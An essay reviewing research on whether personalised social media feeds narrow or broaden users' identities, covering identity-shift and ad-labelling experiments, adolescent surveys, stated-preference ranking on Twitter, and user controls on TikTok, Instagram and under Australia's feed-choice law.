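
A person's partisanship can also stay stable while their other identities fall away. Ilse could name the same party every year for a decade while she stopped thinking of herself as a nurse, then as a musician, and eventually saw herself only as a climber. Her answers to the political surveys would stay the same, but her score on Linville's card sort might fall by half.

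A feed could bring someone's opinions closer to their party's without making them change sides. In the X experiment, the shift in opinion seemed to come mostly from Republicans and Independents, although the sample was too small to be sure. Suppose a Republican who cared most about health care comes to put immigration first, as many other Republicans do. His partisanship hasn't changed, but his priorities are now closer to his party's. To find out whether this happened, researchers would need to measure how closely each person's opinions matched their party's before and after the change of feed, but Gauthier and colleagues asked about policy priorities and current events only at the end.

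## Do feeds change how people see themselves?

In the political experiments, using a different feed for months did not change people's party loyalties. Psychologists have changed other parts of how people describe themselves in a single session, such as how outgoing or environmentally conscious they say they are. They didn't use ranked feeds, but two of the mechanisms they studied could plausibly operate on one. In identity shift, people who present a trait in public come to see themselves as having it. In implied labelling, people who believe a company chose an advert for them because of their own behaviour come to see themselves more as the kind of person the advert implies. Identity shift would affect people who post, while implied labelling could also affect people who only watch.

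### Acting shy on a blog

In *Identity Shift in Computer-Mediated Environments*, Gonzales and Hancock (2008) asked 76 students to answer four questions about themselves, on subjects such as family holidays and what they did with friends. Half had to come across as extroverted and half as introverted, using real experiences that fitted that personality. The cover story was that psychology students were testing their ability to detect personality from writing.

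Some students typed their answers into a private document and saved it under a number. The others gave their name, age, home town and hall of residence, posted their answers to a blog and saw them appear online. All the students then privately rated their own personality on ten scales, such as one from talkative to quiet. Total scores could range from 10 (very introverted) to 110 (very extroverted).

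| Average self-rating | Acted introverted | Acted extroverted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public blog | 63.27 | 76.68 | 13.41 |
| Private document | 80.63 | 71.35 | −9.28 |

The students' self-ratings shifted toward the part they had just played when they wrote on the blog. When they wrote in the private document, their ratings shifted slightly away from it, but that shift could be due to chance.

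Gonzales and Hancock attribute the result to public commitment. A student chooses memories that make her look shy and posts them where readers can identify her. She wants her private view of herself to match what others have seen, so she adopts the trait. They describe an earlier experiment in which people recorded both an introverted and an extroverted performance, and only the one they believed others would watch affected how they saw themselves.

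Most of the effect in the blog experiment came from the students who acted introverted. Those who did so on the blog rated themselves 17 points lower than those who did so in private, while acting extroverted on the blog raised ratings by only 5 points, which could be chance. Each of the four groups had about 19 students, and nobody had rated their personalities beforehand, so some of the 17 points may reflect differences that already existed between the groups.

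It is also unclear how long the change would have lasted. At the end of the session, the researchers asked the students to remember three occasions when they had behaved in the opposite way, to undo any shift. The experiment therefore can't show whether the students had formed a new self-concept or were in a mood that would have worn off within hours.

### A comment under the post

A ranked feed affects how much response a post gets, so it matters whether a response strengthens the identity shift. Walther, Liang and colleagues reported a similar experiment with 212 students in *The Effect of Feedback on Identity Shift in Computer-Mediated Communication* (2011). Half posted to a blog, and half submitted their answers to what they thought was a program for analysing personality. Some students in each half got feedback confirming the trait they had acted out. On the blog, the feedback was a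 comment supposedly from a graduate student. In the other half, the fake program displayed it after five seconds.

Students rated their own extroversion on a scale from 1 to 11. The table shows how much higher the ratings were among those who had acted extroverted than among those who had acted introverted.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Public blog | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Private program | 1.20 | 0.64 |

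On this scale, the gap on the blog in 2008 was 1.34. Walther and colleagues found almost no gap when people posted to a blog without getting a response, so they did not replicate the original effect. One possible reason is that they didn't ask the bloggers for their names. If the 2008 effect depended on readers being able to identify the writer, it should be stronger on Facebook, where people mostly use their own names, than on Reddit, where they mostly don't.

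Walther and colleagues conclude that feedback magnifies identity shift. The averages point that way in both rows, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Their main test asked whether the eight group averages followed a predicted pattern, and part of that pattern was that people who acted extroverted would rate themselves as more extroverted. That part alone, with feedback and publicity left out, fitted the data just as well. Based on the published averages, feedback widened the gap by about 0.7 points, with a margin of error of about 0.9.

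The firmer result is that acting out a trait changed people's self-ratings, by about 0.4 standard deviations across the whole experiment. This may have little to do with an audience. Someone who has just been remembering quiet evenings at home may rate herself as less sociable because those evenings are still on her mind.

The fake program is perhaps the most relevant part for feeds, because a feed also responds automatically to what someone has done, although with more videos instead of a description of their personality. The program's verdict seems to have worked about as well as a person's comment, and it didn't make students feel more observed.

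*An Explication of Identity Shift Theory* (Carr, Kim and colleagues, 2021, including Gonzales and Hancock) later drew published and unpublished studies together into a theory. According to the theory, public access and confirming feedback strengthen the shift, but it happens only if people connect the presentation with their own identity and see the presented self as someone they could be. These conditions are sensible, but they make the theory harder to disprove. If a shift doesn't appear, defenders of the theory can say that the participants never saw the presented self as a possibility, unless the researchers asked about that in advance.

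### From one blog post to years of climbing clips

In Ilse's case, identity shift would start with her climbing clips, which get far more likes than her band's recordings. Ranking would show the clips to more people, and she would post more of them under her own name. Strangers would praise her as a climber, and she would come to see herself more as one.

There is some evidence for each step, but nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence. Likes had only a small effect on people's choice of topic in the Reddit and Twitter data, so they may not change what people post enough to have much effect on how they see themselves. Posting could still affect Ilse more than it affected the students, who posted once, because she might post for ten years. Gonzales and Hancock suggest that repeating a performance in public could gradually produce a lasting change, which is plausible but goes well beyond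 what one session can show.

Ilse also chooses what to post, while the researchers decided at random which students would act introverted. The students' personalities therefore can't explain why they played the part, but Ilse posts about climbing partly because she already thinks of herself as a climber. A survey would find that people who post a lot about climbing see themselves as climbers, even if posting had no effect on how they see themselves.

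Even a strong shift in identity wouldn't necessarily narrow how someone sees themselves. Introversion and extroversion are opposite ends of one scale, so moving towards one means moving away from the other, but climbing and music aren't opposites. Ilse could feel more like a climber after a hundred successful clips and no less like an accordionist. The experiments measured only the trait that people had presented, so they can't show whether other parts of the self-concept weaken as that trait strengthens.

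### When an advert seems to know you

The idea of implied labelling builds on older research into explicit labels. The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too* describes a classic study in which people who had just given to charity were more likely to give again if someone called them charitable. A person who thinks about why an advert appeared can infer a label for herself, even though the advert doesn't state one.

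Suppose Mira sees an advert for watercolour paper. She learns nothing about herself if she assumes that everyone gets it, but if she believes it appeared because of what she has been reading, she may conclude that an advertiser considers her artistic. If that seems plausible given what she remembers doing, she may start to think of herself as slightly more artistic, and perhaps buy the paper.

*An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) tested in four studies whether targeted adverts change how people see themselves. In one, 188 college students spent ten minutes online. Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* reports that people felt more environmentally conscious after receiving an advert for a "green" product that they knew was targeted at them because of their browsing. Untargeted adverts and those aimed at people's demographic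 group didn't have this effect. The change in how people saw themselves then affected what they intended to buy and other behaviour related to the label the advert implied.

The comparison with other kinds of targeting shows that this is more than ordinary persuasion. If an advert for a green product simply reminded people of the environment, it should have worked however the company had chosen its audience. French (2018) reported a related effect with career recommendations based on women's Facebook data, which suggests that labelling isn't limited to adverts, though the experiment was not the same.

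In one way, labelling resembles a feed more closely than identity shift does, because people don't have to perform anything. They only have to see something and believe that they were shown it because of their behaviour. Few people probably believed this about real adverts in 2016, which would have limited the effect, since surveys suggested that few knew what the small icon on targeted adverts meant. Most TikTok users, however, know that their feed is personalised.

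But an advert is a single item, and people may see hundreds of videos a day. When everything in a feed is personalised, one pottery video is very weak evidence about the viewer. A long run of them is stronger evidence, though not as strong as it might seem. If Mira's feed shows her forty running videos because of one inference about her, she has received one piece of evidence that she is a runner, repeated forty times. It is an empirical question whether people count it once or forty times, and whether they eventually stop noticing.

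Summers and colleagues also found that the effect appeared only when the targeting was at least moderately accurate, so that people could connect the label with something they had done. This fits with what the teenagers told interviewers about videos unlike them being a glitch. It also suggests that labelling mostly strengthens traits people already partly recognise in themselves, so a week of golf videos is unlikely to convince Ilse that she is a golfer.

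But a plausible label can still be wrong. Farah may have been shown conservative posts only because of her address. If labelling depends on what people believe about the targeting, a mistaken belief could affect them as much as a correct one. Farah also tried to become less conservative, so a label may change how someone sees themselves while pushing their behaviour away from it.

Labelling is consistent with both sides of the dispute over narrowing. It could make a runner with a feed full of running feel more like a runner. It could also explain how Hao came to give more weight to being bisexual, which seems to have broadened how he sees himself. As far as anyone knows, the participants who came to feel greener also added a trait without losing any others.

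### Thirty-two studies of adolescents

The experiments show that self-descriptions can change, but a student's answers at the end of a session are weak evidence of who she will be in three years. Surveys of adolescents are closer to ordinary life but lack random assignment. *A Systematic Review of Social Media Use and Adolescent Identity Development* (Avci, Baams and Kretschmer, 2024) covers 32 studies with a total of 19,658 participants, whose average age was about 16.

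Twelve of the studies measured self-concept clarity, ten by surveying people once and two by following them over time. They related clarity to different things, including time online, comparing oneself with others, and presenting an idealised self. The middle column of the table sorts the twelve by result, and the last column leaves out three with a doubtful measure.

| Link between social media use and clarity | All 12 studies | Without the three |
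|---|---|---|
| Lower clarity | 4 | 4 |
| Higher clarity | 4 | 1 |
| Mixed | 2 | 2 |
| No link | 2 | 2 |

The results of the full set of studies look evenly split, but Avci and colleagues note that three of the studies defined identity partly in terms of being a social media user. All three found a positive link. Someone who uses Facebook all day will probably agree that using it is part of who they are, but this doesn't make the rest of their self-concept any clearer. Two of the three studies also come from the same group of researchers in Singapore and have exactly 4,920 participants each, so they are probably one survey, which the total of 19,658 participants counts twice.

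Without those three, the results lean towards lower self-concept clarity, but they don't show that social media caused it. Adolescents who presented themselves online much as they were in person tended to have clearer self-concepts, while those who presented an idealised version tended to have less clear ones. Presenting an idealised version might make people less sure of who they are, but those who are already unsure also have more reason to do it.

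The two studies that followed people over time are only slightly more helpful, and both lost more than a fifth of their participants. One, with 219 American students, found that those who compared their abilities with other people's on social media tended to be less clear about themselves, both at the time and later. The other asked 218 students how much supportive feedback they got on Facebook and found no significant link with how clear they were about themselves. That counts slightly against the idea that an approving audience makes people more certain of the self they present.

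The review also covers identity exploration, which means questioning one's existing commitments and trying out alternatives. Adolescents who posted, edited their profiles or took on different roles online tended to explore more, but time spent online had no consistent link with exploration. Some of the evidence relies on a broad definition of exploration. In one American phone survey of 500 young people, those who had built a personal homepage were more likely to have pretended to be someone else. Avci and colleagues count this as exploration, though they acknowledge that adolescents also pretend to be older to get around age limits.

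None of this evidence isolates the effect of ranking. The studies mostly concern Facebook, Instagram, MySpace and blogs, or don't name a platform, and none names TikTok. They measure what adolescents did and for how long, so a teenager scrolling a personalised feed and one reading friends' posts in chronological order could get the same score. The review also excluded studies of sexual, religious, ethnic and professional identities, the kinds people talk about in the discovery stories.

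### Short videos and 721 young adolescents

A more recent survey of 721 early adolescents covered short-video apps, where ranking determines most of what users see. Those who used the apps more intensely had lower self-concept clarity, according to *Taming the endless scroll?* (Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues, 2026), a review of 42 studies of young people and short videos.

Heavier use was linked to a less clear sense of self through two statistical paths. In the first, heavier users reported more flow, the state of being so absorbed that one loses track of time, and people who reported more flow were less clear about themselves. In the second, flow was linked to self-expansion, roughly the sense of gaining new perspectives and abilities online, which was also linked to lower clarity. The paths had coefficients of −0.12 and −0.08, which together imply that someone one standard deviation above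 average in use would be about 0.2 standard deviations below average in clarity, at roughly the 42nd percentile.

Everyone answered the survey once, so it is unknown whether heavy use or low self-concept clarity came first. Ebster and colleagues point out that adolescents who are unsure of themselves may seek out absorbing videos to escape the feeling. A third factor, such as closeness to parents, could also produce both. In the Chinese study of changing self-concept clarity, Yang and colleagues found that students with closer relationships with their parents were more likely to move from the middle group to the clearest one. If those students also spend fewer evenings alone with their phones, heavy use and low clarity would be correlated even if the videos had no effect on clarity.

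Some evidence suggests that low self-concept clarity can come first. In *Is using TikTok stressful?*, Dodan and Negru-Subtirica (2025) surveyed 328 adolescents twice, three months apart, about clarity and about approval anxiety, or worry about how others on TikTok will respond to them. Adolescents with less clear self-concepts in the first survey tended to worry more in the second, and those who worried more in the first tended to have less clear self-concepts in the second. A single survey would have found the same link, but researchers might have assumed that it ran in only one direction.

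Other surveys suggest that social media can help. Li, Fung and colleagues surveyed 1,817 adolescents, and their article's title says that the nature of social network use "fosters" a sense of identity. But this was also a one-off survey, which can't show cause and effect, so "fosters" is too strong, as "erodes" would be.

### Unclear and narrow are different problems

Even if better studies showed that short videos make adolescents less clear about themselves, it wouldn't follow that their identities had narrowed, because clarity and breadth can vary separately. Ilse, for example, could have a broad or narrow identity and be clear or unclear about it.

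| | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear** | She is certain that she is a climber and thinks of herself as little else | She is certain that she is a nurse, a climber, a musician and a campaigner |
| **Unclear** | She thinks of herself only as a climber, but some days doubts that she is a real one | She is trying out all four roles and can't say which are really hers |

The standard clarity scale measures how sure people are of who they are, while Linville's card sort measures how many distinct roles they see themselves in. If Ilse sorts the 33 trait cards into four piles of 8, 8, 8 and 9, one for each part of her life, her self-complexity score is about 2.0. If she later makes only one pile, with 8 cards for climbing, and leaves the other 25 unsorted, her score falls to 0.8. Her clarity might well rise, though, because she no longer has to reconcile being a patient nurse with shouting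 at council meetings.

A 14-year-old might move in the opposite direction. She starts out with a settled view of herself as a good student and a swimmer, then discovers theatre, anime and environmental politics in her feed. For a year she describes herself differently every month. Her self-complexity goes up but her clarity goes down, so researchers who measured only clarity would record this as harm.

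The survey of 721 adolescents may contain slight evidence of this. One of its two paths to lower clarity ran through self-expansion, so some of the adolescents who were less clear about themselves may have been those who felt they were gaining something new. This is far from showing that their identities broadened, but it fits broadening at least as well as narrowing.

The argument that feeds narrow the self seems to predict higher clarity, because people who adopted a simple, consistent picture of themselves from their feeds should describe themselves in much the same way from day to day. Lower clarity among heavy users would count slightly against that version of the argument, even though it sounds like support. Šucha's hypothesis of identity capture has the same problem.

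A person's sense of self can become both broader and clearer. Yang and colleagues cite research in which living abroad made people clearer about who they were, though it presumably also gave them new sides. Someone who moves to Lisbon and finds that she is still stubborn and funny learns that those traits don't depend on where she lives.

### The experiment that seems to be missing

No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether ranking narrows or broadens people's identities, by randomly assigning them to more or less personalised feeds and then measuring their self-complexity or identity exploration. The large platform experiments randomised feeds but measured politics, viewing or posting. The laboratory experiments measured how people saw themselves, but they varied a performance or an advert rather than a feed. The adolescent surveys measured identity, but participants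 chose their own apps.

Such an experiment looks feasible. Researchers could give half of a large group of volunteers their usual personalised feed and the other half a feed of generally popular videos, for six months or a year. Everyone would do the card sort and answer questions about exploration and clarity before and after. With all three measures, researchers could distinguish people whose view of themselves had narrowed from people who had only become less sure of who they were.

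A study of whether feeds change how people see themselves would need a large but not impossible number of participants. If it measured identity only at the end, it would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference of 0.1 standard deviations. Measuring identity at the start as well would reduce that number, because people's relative positions tend to persist. Yang and colleagues cite an analysis that put the correlation between earlier and later self-concept clarity at 0.75. With that correlation, about 690 people per group would be enough. Self-complexity may be less stable, in which case the study would need more people.

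The harder problem is that people shown the popular videos might find them dull and spend less time on the feed. If they used that time to take up an instrument or see more of their friends, their self-complexity could rise, and the personalised feed would appear to reduce self-complexity even if it had no effect. The researchers could add a third group that kept its personalised feed but had a daily time limit.

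The average change could also be zero because personalisation broadened half the participants and narrowed the rest, so the researchers would have to state beforehand which participants they expected it to broaden and which to narrow. One reasonable guess is that a feed broadens people like Hao, who have an interest they have hardly explored, and narrows people like Ilse, who have several interests, one of which performs much better than the others.

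## Do feeds serve what people want on reflection, and can users steer them?

A feed could leave people's self-concepts unchanged and still fill their evenings with videos they wish they didn't watch. Brown considers this a separate way of failing to be oneself, one that counts against feeds even if they sometimes help people understand who they are. He takes the idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A smoker's desire for a cigarette is first-order, while his wish not to want cigarettes is second-order because it is about another desire. Frankfurt thought that people's wills are their own when they act on desires they endorse on reflection. On this view, an addict who hates his addiction is more like a bystander to his own actions.

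Brown argues that engagement-ranked feeds push people towards the addict's position, because clicks and viewing time reveal so little about second-order desires. The economist Amartya Sen made the underlying point in the 1970s. Someone who sees a man light a cigarette can't tell whether he is enjoying a reward or ashamed of having bought another packet.

### Twelve seconds of video

Brown imagines skipping one video and then stopping at the next for twelve seconds. The platform will probably show him more videos like the second one. He gives six reasons he might have stopped, and they would justify quite different feeds.

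| Why he stopped at the second video | What he would like to see next |
|---|---|
| He enjoys videos like it | More like the second |
| It was eye-catching | Either kind, since he has no preference |
| It was eye-catching, but he thinks such videos waste his time | More like the first, which he skipped |
| It was eye-catching, but he thinks both kinds waste his time | Something else entirely |
| His spouse was talking to him | The twelve seconds are no guide |
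| He was hate-watching it | No more like the second |

A longer viewing record would solve part of the problem. Brown's spouse is unlikely to interrupt him at every video about celebrity feuds, so the interruptions would average out over a few hundred videos. But if Brown finds these videos eye-catching and also considers them a waste of time, he may stop at them every time. More data would then help the platform predict what he watches, but it wouldn't show that he would rather watch something else.

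Brown concludes that nobody can infer second-order desires from behavioural data. That seems right about clicks and viewing time but too strong about behaviour in general, because people also act on their second thoughts. Brown himself cites an experiment in which the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let people set screen-time limits that they couldn't easily override. Setting such a limit is much better evidence of what people want on reflection than the scrolling it prevents. Without being paid to, 78 per cent set limits that restricted their use, and they were still using them in the final weeks. The experiment reduced screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks.

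However, these limits restricted time rather than content, and someone can like everything in a feed but still want to spend less time on it.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Researchers can also ask people what they want to see. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked feed and the first ten from a newest-first feed of the accounts that person followed. They then showed each participant these tweets in random order and asked, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it (yes, no or indifferent).

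People preferred the ranked tweets, but only by 0.06 standard deviations. If a yes counts as 1, indifference as 0 and a no as −1, this is equivalent to at most three in every hundred tweets changing from a no to a yes. For political tweets, they preferred the newest-first feed by 0.18 standard deviations.

Political tweets in the ranked feed were also angrier. About 62 per cent expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the newest-first feed, and 46 per cent expressed hostility towards the author's political opponents, compared with 38 per cent. As Milli and colleagues point out, Twitter's ranking greatly affects how long people spend there, yet they barely preferred the tweets it chose. We would expect this if Brown's argument is right.

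Milli and colleagues then tried ranking by stated preference. For each person, they made a new feed of the ten tweets that person had rated highest out of roughly twenty. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-ranked feed. But almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The new feed also contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents.

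Giving people what they said they wanted made their feeds more pleasant and more one-sided. Engagement ranking made feeds less pleasant and less one-sided. Political opponents supplied 16 per cent of the political tweets in the engagement-ranked feed, compared with 11 per cent in the newest-first feed.

A feed ranked by stated preferences may not have to be one-sided. Ratings had only three options, so many tweets tied, and Milli and colleagues first broke ties at random. When they instead ranked the less hostile of the tied tweets higher, the feed matched people's stated preferences just as well, was much less divisive and no longer reinforced echo chambers. They also had only about twenty tweets per person to rank, half of them selected for engagement. People might have welcomed more tweets from opponents if more of those tweets had been civil.

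Stated preferences aren't quite reflective preferences either. The participants answered right after reading each tweet. A Democrat might want more tweets mocking Republicans and also wish he enjoyed them less, but the question captured only the first desire.

### A week with a less personalised feed

People may not know what they think of an alternative feed until they have used it. In *For you vs. for everyone* (2025), 88 TikTok users spent a week on their usual feed and then a week on a less personalised one. They answered daily surveys and sent in screenshots of their usage data. In the second week, they used TikTok less often and for less time, and reported better self-regulation, but they enjoyed it less.

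Better self-regulation may just mean that the videos were easier to stop watching. A smoker who switches to a brand he dislikes will probably smoke less without gaining any willpower, though he might still be glad he switched.

The study had no comparison group, and everyone used the less personalised feed second. If answering questions about TikTok every day makes people use it less, some of that effect would have been attributed to the feed. Participants also enjoyed TikTok less with the less personalised feed, so people might not choose it on reflection. Letting participants choose between the feeds for a third week, after they had tried both, would better test what they wanted.

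### Attention

Some people would object to their feeds, on reflection, because they believe short videos are ruining their concentration. In their review, Ebster and colleagues found that heavy viewing, typically four hours a day or more, was associated with more inattention. The link was small to moderate, with a coefficient of about 0.30.

One of the studies measured the brain activity of 29 Austrian students while they watched for rare white circles among frequent white triangles. The 14 who said they watched short videos for more than four hours a day had a weaker brain response to the circles than the 15 who watched for less than three, which researchers usually interpret as a sign of less attention to the task. In a survey of 933 Egyptian undergraduates, watching reels was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of screening positive for ADHD.

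Neither of these directly measures sustained attention. The brain response occurs about a third of a second after the circle appears, which is very different from reading a difficult chapter for forty minutes.

The evidence in the review is also weak. Of the 42 studies, 88 per cent surveyed people only once, about three-quarters came from China, and all relied on people's own estimates of how much they watched. Ebster and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low in 12 studies and very low in the other 30. Distractible people may also be drawn to short videos. Data from 563 Chinese students fitted a model in which inattention led to boredom, which led to problematic viewing.

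Daily hours of use also can't separate the effect of ranking from the effects of fast cuts and endless scrolling. The study in the review that comes closest to isolating the effect of ranking covered 822 Chinese pupils, and those who relied more on the personalised feed had slightly worse working memory (a correlation of −0.15).

Another study in the review is more relevant to Brown's argument because it separated how much people used TikTok from how often their use conflicted with their own goals. Among 249 adolescents, putting off going to bed had a correlation of 0.53 with conflicting use and 0.28 with the amount of use. Among 222 university students, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.06. Conflicting use and putting off bedtime overlap, since scrolling when you meant to be asleep is an example of both. Even so, the amount of use seems to be a poor guide to whether people are watching against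 their own wishes.

### Pressing "Not Interested"

To avoid a topic, TikTok users can skip videos about it or mark them "Not Interested". In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested both methods with automated accounts on the mobile app. Each account searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting and watched 25 videos. It then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on its topic and skipping the rest. The cooking account received 89 cooking videos, compared with 17 for an account that skipped everything.

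The researchers then copied that viewing history to several new accounts and had them respond to the topic in different ways. In a first test with cooking, the topic made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for accounts that kept watching, 16 per cent for those that skipped it and 4.75 per cent for those that used the button. About ten presses per account were enough to bring the share down to that last figure, which is close to what an account with no history of watching cooking videos received. In the full experiment, with five runs per topic, the button worked significantly better than skipping in 10 of the 15 runs.

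The accounts that used the button watched each video before marking it, so TikTok received two conflicting signals. It gave more weight to the button than to the viewing, at least while the accounts kept pressing it. This doesn't fit an argument Brown cites, that recommenders treat behaviour as more truthful than what users say about their preferences.

For the next 200 videos, some accounts went back to watching their topic, while others with the same history kept rejecting it. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when an account that had gone back received significantly more videos on the topic than its counterpart.

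| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The table may understate how often topics came back. With 200 videos per account, even a topic that doubled from 10 videos to 20 wouldn't have counted as a relapse.

Some of these relapses are what a user would want. If Ilse rejects cooking videos in January and takes up cooking in June, she would be annoyed if TikTok had hidden them for good. But a man trying to stop gambling might start watching betting videos again after a bad day and regret it the next morning. The accounts in the experiment could represent either person, and TikTok would have the same record for both. This is the same problem as with the twelve seconds, but here TikTok also has an earlier statement of what the user wanted. It could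 ask whether he has changed his mind before showing him more.

Few people would be as persistent as these accounts, which rejected every video they recognised as on-topic. Kaplan and colleagues stress that their results don't contradict users who say the button hasn't worked for them.

Many people may not use TikTok's "Not Interested" option. To reach it, they have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video. Vera and Ghosh (2025), in *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search*, interviewed 14 current and former TikTok users about videos they didn't want. Nine had tried scrolling past quickly, which is usually a weaker signal than "Not Interested", and only two had used the option itself. One complained that a single search had shaped the feed for the next five weeks. Another kept seeing "that girl" videos, in which women get up at five, drink green juice and exercise before work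 or study. This person felt almost under orders to live the same way, and eventually deleted the account. Vera and Ghosh had looked for people with unwanted videos, so the interviews can't show how common such experiences are.

### Topic lists and default feeds

Instagram has a more visible control called "Your Algorithm", which shows people the topics Instagram has inferred from their activity and lets them edit the list to change what they see. Instagram began testing it on Reels, its short videos, in October 2025, expanded it to the Explore page in April 2026, and announced in June that it would add it to the main feed (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*).

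The list lets people see part of their profile, which is one of the things Brown wants, but it doesn't show how a topic got there. If Farah's platform had a similar list, she could remove conservative religious posts from it. She still wouldn't learn that they were there because of her address, and might go on believing that she behaved like a conservative.

Australia is trying to give people more control over their default feeds. Under the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), platforms must ask new and existing users whether they want to see personalised recommendations or posts from the friends and creators they follow when they open the app. This is more modest than a switch to chronological defaults, which is how *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) introduced the plan in September.

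Parliament passed the law on 25 November (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*). But the vote only gave the minister the power to make detailed rules about the choice of feed, and the government is still consulting on them (GeekRadar, 2026, *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands*). The wider law has a 12-month transition period. The plan also doesn't specify how platforms must order posts from accounts people follow, so platforms may still be able to rank those posts by predicted engagement.

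Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, reports that most experts would have preferred an opt-in system, in which people get recommendations only if they ask. Defaults may well matter more than preferences. Most people in the 2023 experiment on X had been using the ranked feed, which was the default. Yet in a 2026 American poll, YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, only 26 per cent preferred algorithmic feeds, and 46 per cent preferred chronological ones. The two groups aren't directly comparable, but many people probably use a ranked feed because they have never changed the setting.

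The heaviest users in the poll leaned the other way, with 44 per cent preferring algorithmic feeds and 38 per cent chronological ones. This may be because people who like ranked feeds spend more time on social media, or because years of use have improved heavy users' feeds or changed their tastes. These users aren't obviously like Frankfurt's addict, since they tend to say they prefer the feed they use so much. Heavy users also produce more of the clicks that platforms learn from, so a platform that judges a feed by total engagement will give their preferences more weight.

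Meta and other companies say that people claim to want chronological feeds but engage less when they get them. Lower engagement doesn't show that people are wrong about what they want, since a smoker can buy a packet every day and still want to quit. But people may also ask for a chronological feed without considering how dull it could be. The loss of enjoyment in the TikTok study suggests that some would change their minds.

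As the experiment on X suggested, the old ranking still influences even a feed made up only of accounts a person follows. An Australian who chooses the new default after ten years on a platform will get a feed that past recommendations helped to shape.

### What Brown's proposals would change

Brown wants feeds to be controllable, so people can act on their second-order desires, and explainable, so they don't draw false conclusions about themselves. Platforms could survey their users more often, or let outside organisations provide alternative rankings, an approach the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and others call middleware. A group of universities, for instance, could offer a filter that identifies sources they consider reliable. Brown also discusses feeds that people could instruct in ordinary language, as they would a chatbot.

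He accepts that many people see little point in using the controls they already have, but says this finding applies only to existing tools. That is fair, although a feed that takes instructions still requires people to decide what they want and say so, and they may not want to discuss their long-term goals with an app late at night.

Asking people also changes little if the platform gives their answers a low weight. Consider a feed that scores each video as

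Chance of finishing it + w × chance of saying they want more like it

where w is the weight of the stated preference. A viewer has a 0.6 chance of finishing a betting video but only a 0.1 chance of wanting more. For a cooking video, the chances are 0.4 and 0.7. If w is 0.2, the betting video wins by 0.62 to 0.54. If w is 0.5, the cooking video wins by 0.75 to 0.65. The order changes when w passes one third, so a platform could survey its users every day and still show them what they say they don't want.

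Explanations may not be enough either. Ebster and colleagues describe a study of Chinese university students in which those who feared missing out, or felt attached to celebrities, scrolled more compulsively. Greater awareness of the algorithm partly explained the link. The researchers suspected that these students used their knowledge to get more of what already absorbed them. They surveyed the students only once, so they can't establish this, but the finding is a reason not to assume that people who understand their feeds will use them more wisely.

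A feed built on stated interests could fix people's image of themselves as firmly as one built on clicks, because people tend to list interests that match who they already think they are. If Ilse has begun to see herself mainly as a climber, she might enter climbing and forget the accordion, although she still watches accordion videos whenever they appear. Tess might have marked videos by lesbians "Not Interested" a year before she came out. She might have wanted not to want them at the time, and a feed that respected this second-order desire would have removed something she later valued.

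The effects of past clicks can be just as hard to escape. The woman whose Explore page was still full of Disney from a phase at 16 could have removed the topic in seconds if she'd had a list to edit. She knew she had changed, whereas Tess at first didn't realize that about herself.

Seeing the topic list could also change how people see themselves, since it labels them more explicitly than the targeted adverts that had this effect. Writing a private list is probably less likely to do so than performing for an audience, judging by the 2008 blog experiment. Nobody seems to have tested whether topic lists have this effect.

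Brown suggests that platforms tell people about patterns in their behaviour, so that user control doesn't prevent discoveries like House's. For example, a survey could mention that someone often engages with posts popular among LGBTQ people and ask whether they would like more. This would give people control while prompting them to reflect. But the question would also label the person, possibly wrongly, and someone else might see it. Explaining the reason for the guess and letting people answer later would be safer.

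Platforms could also treat a stated interest as a strong preference and keep testing a few videos on other topics. In Mira's feed, replacing one of ten running videos with a painting video would reduce the number of engagements by only 0.05 on average, and it would let her show that her interests had changed. But the man who is trying to stop gambling should be able to exclude betting videos from these tests until he decides otherwise.
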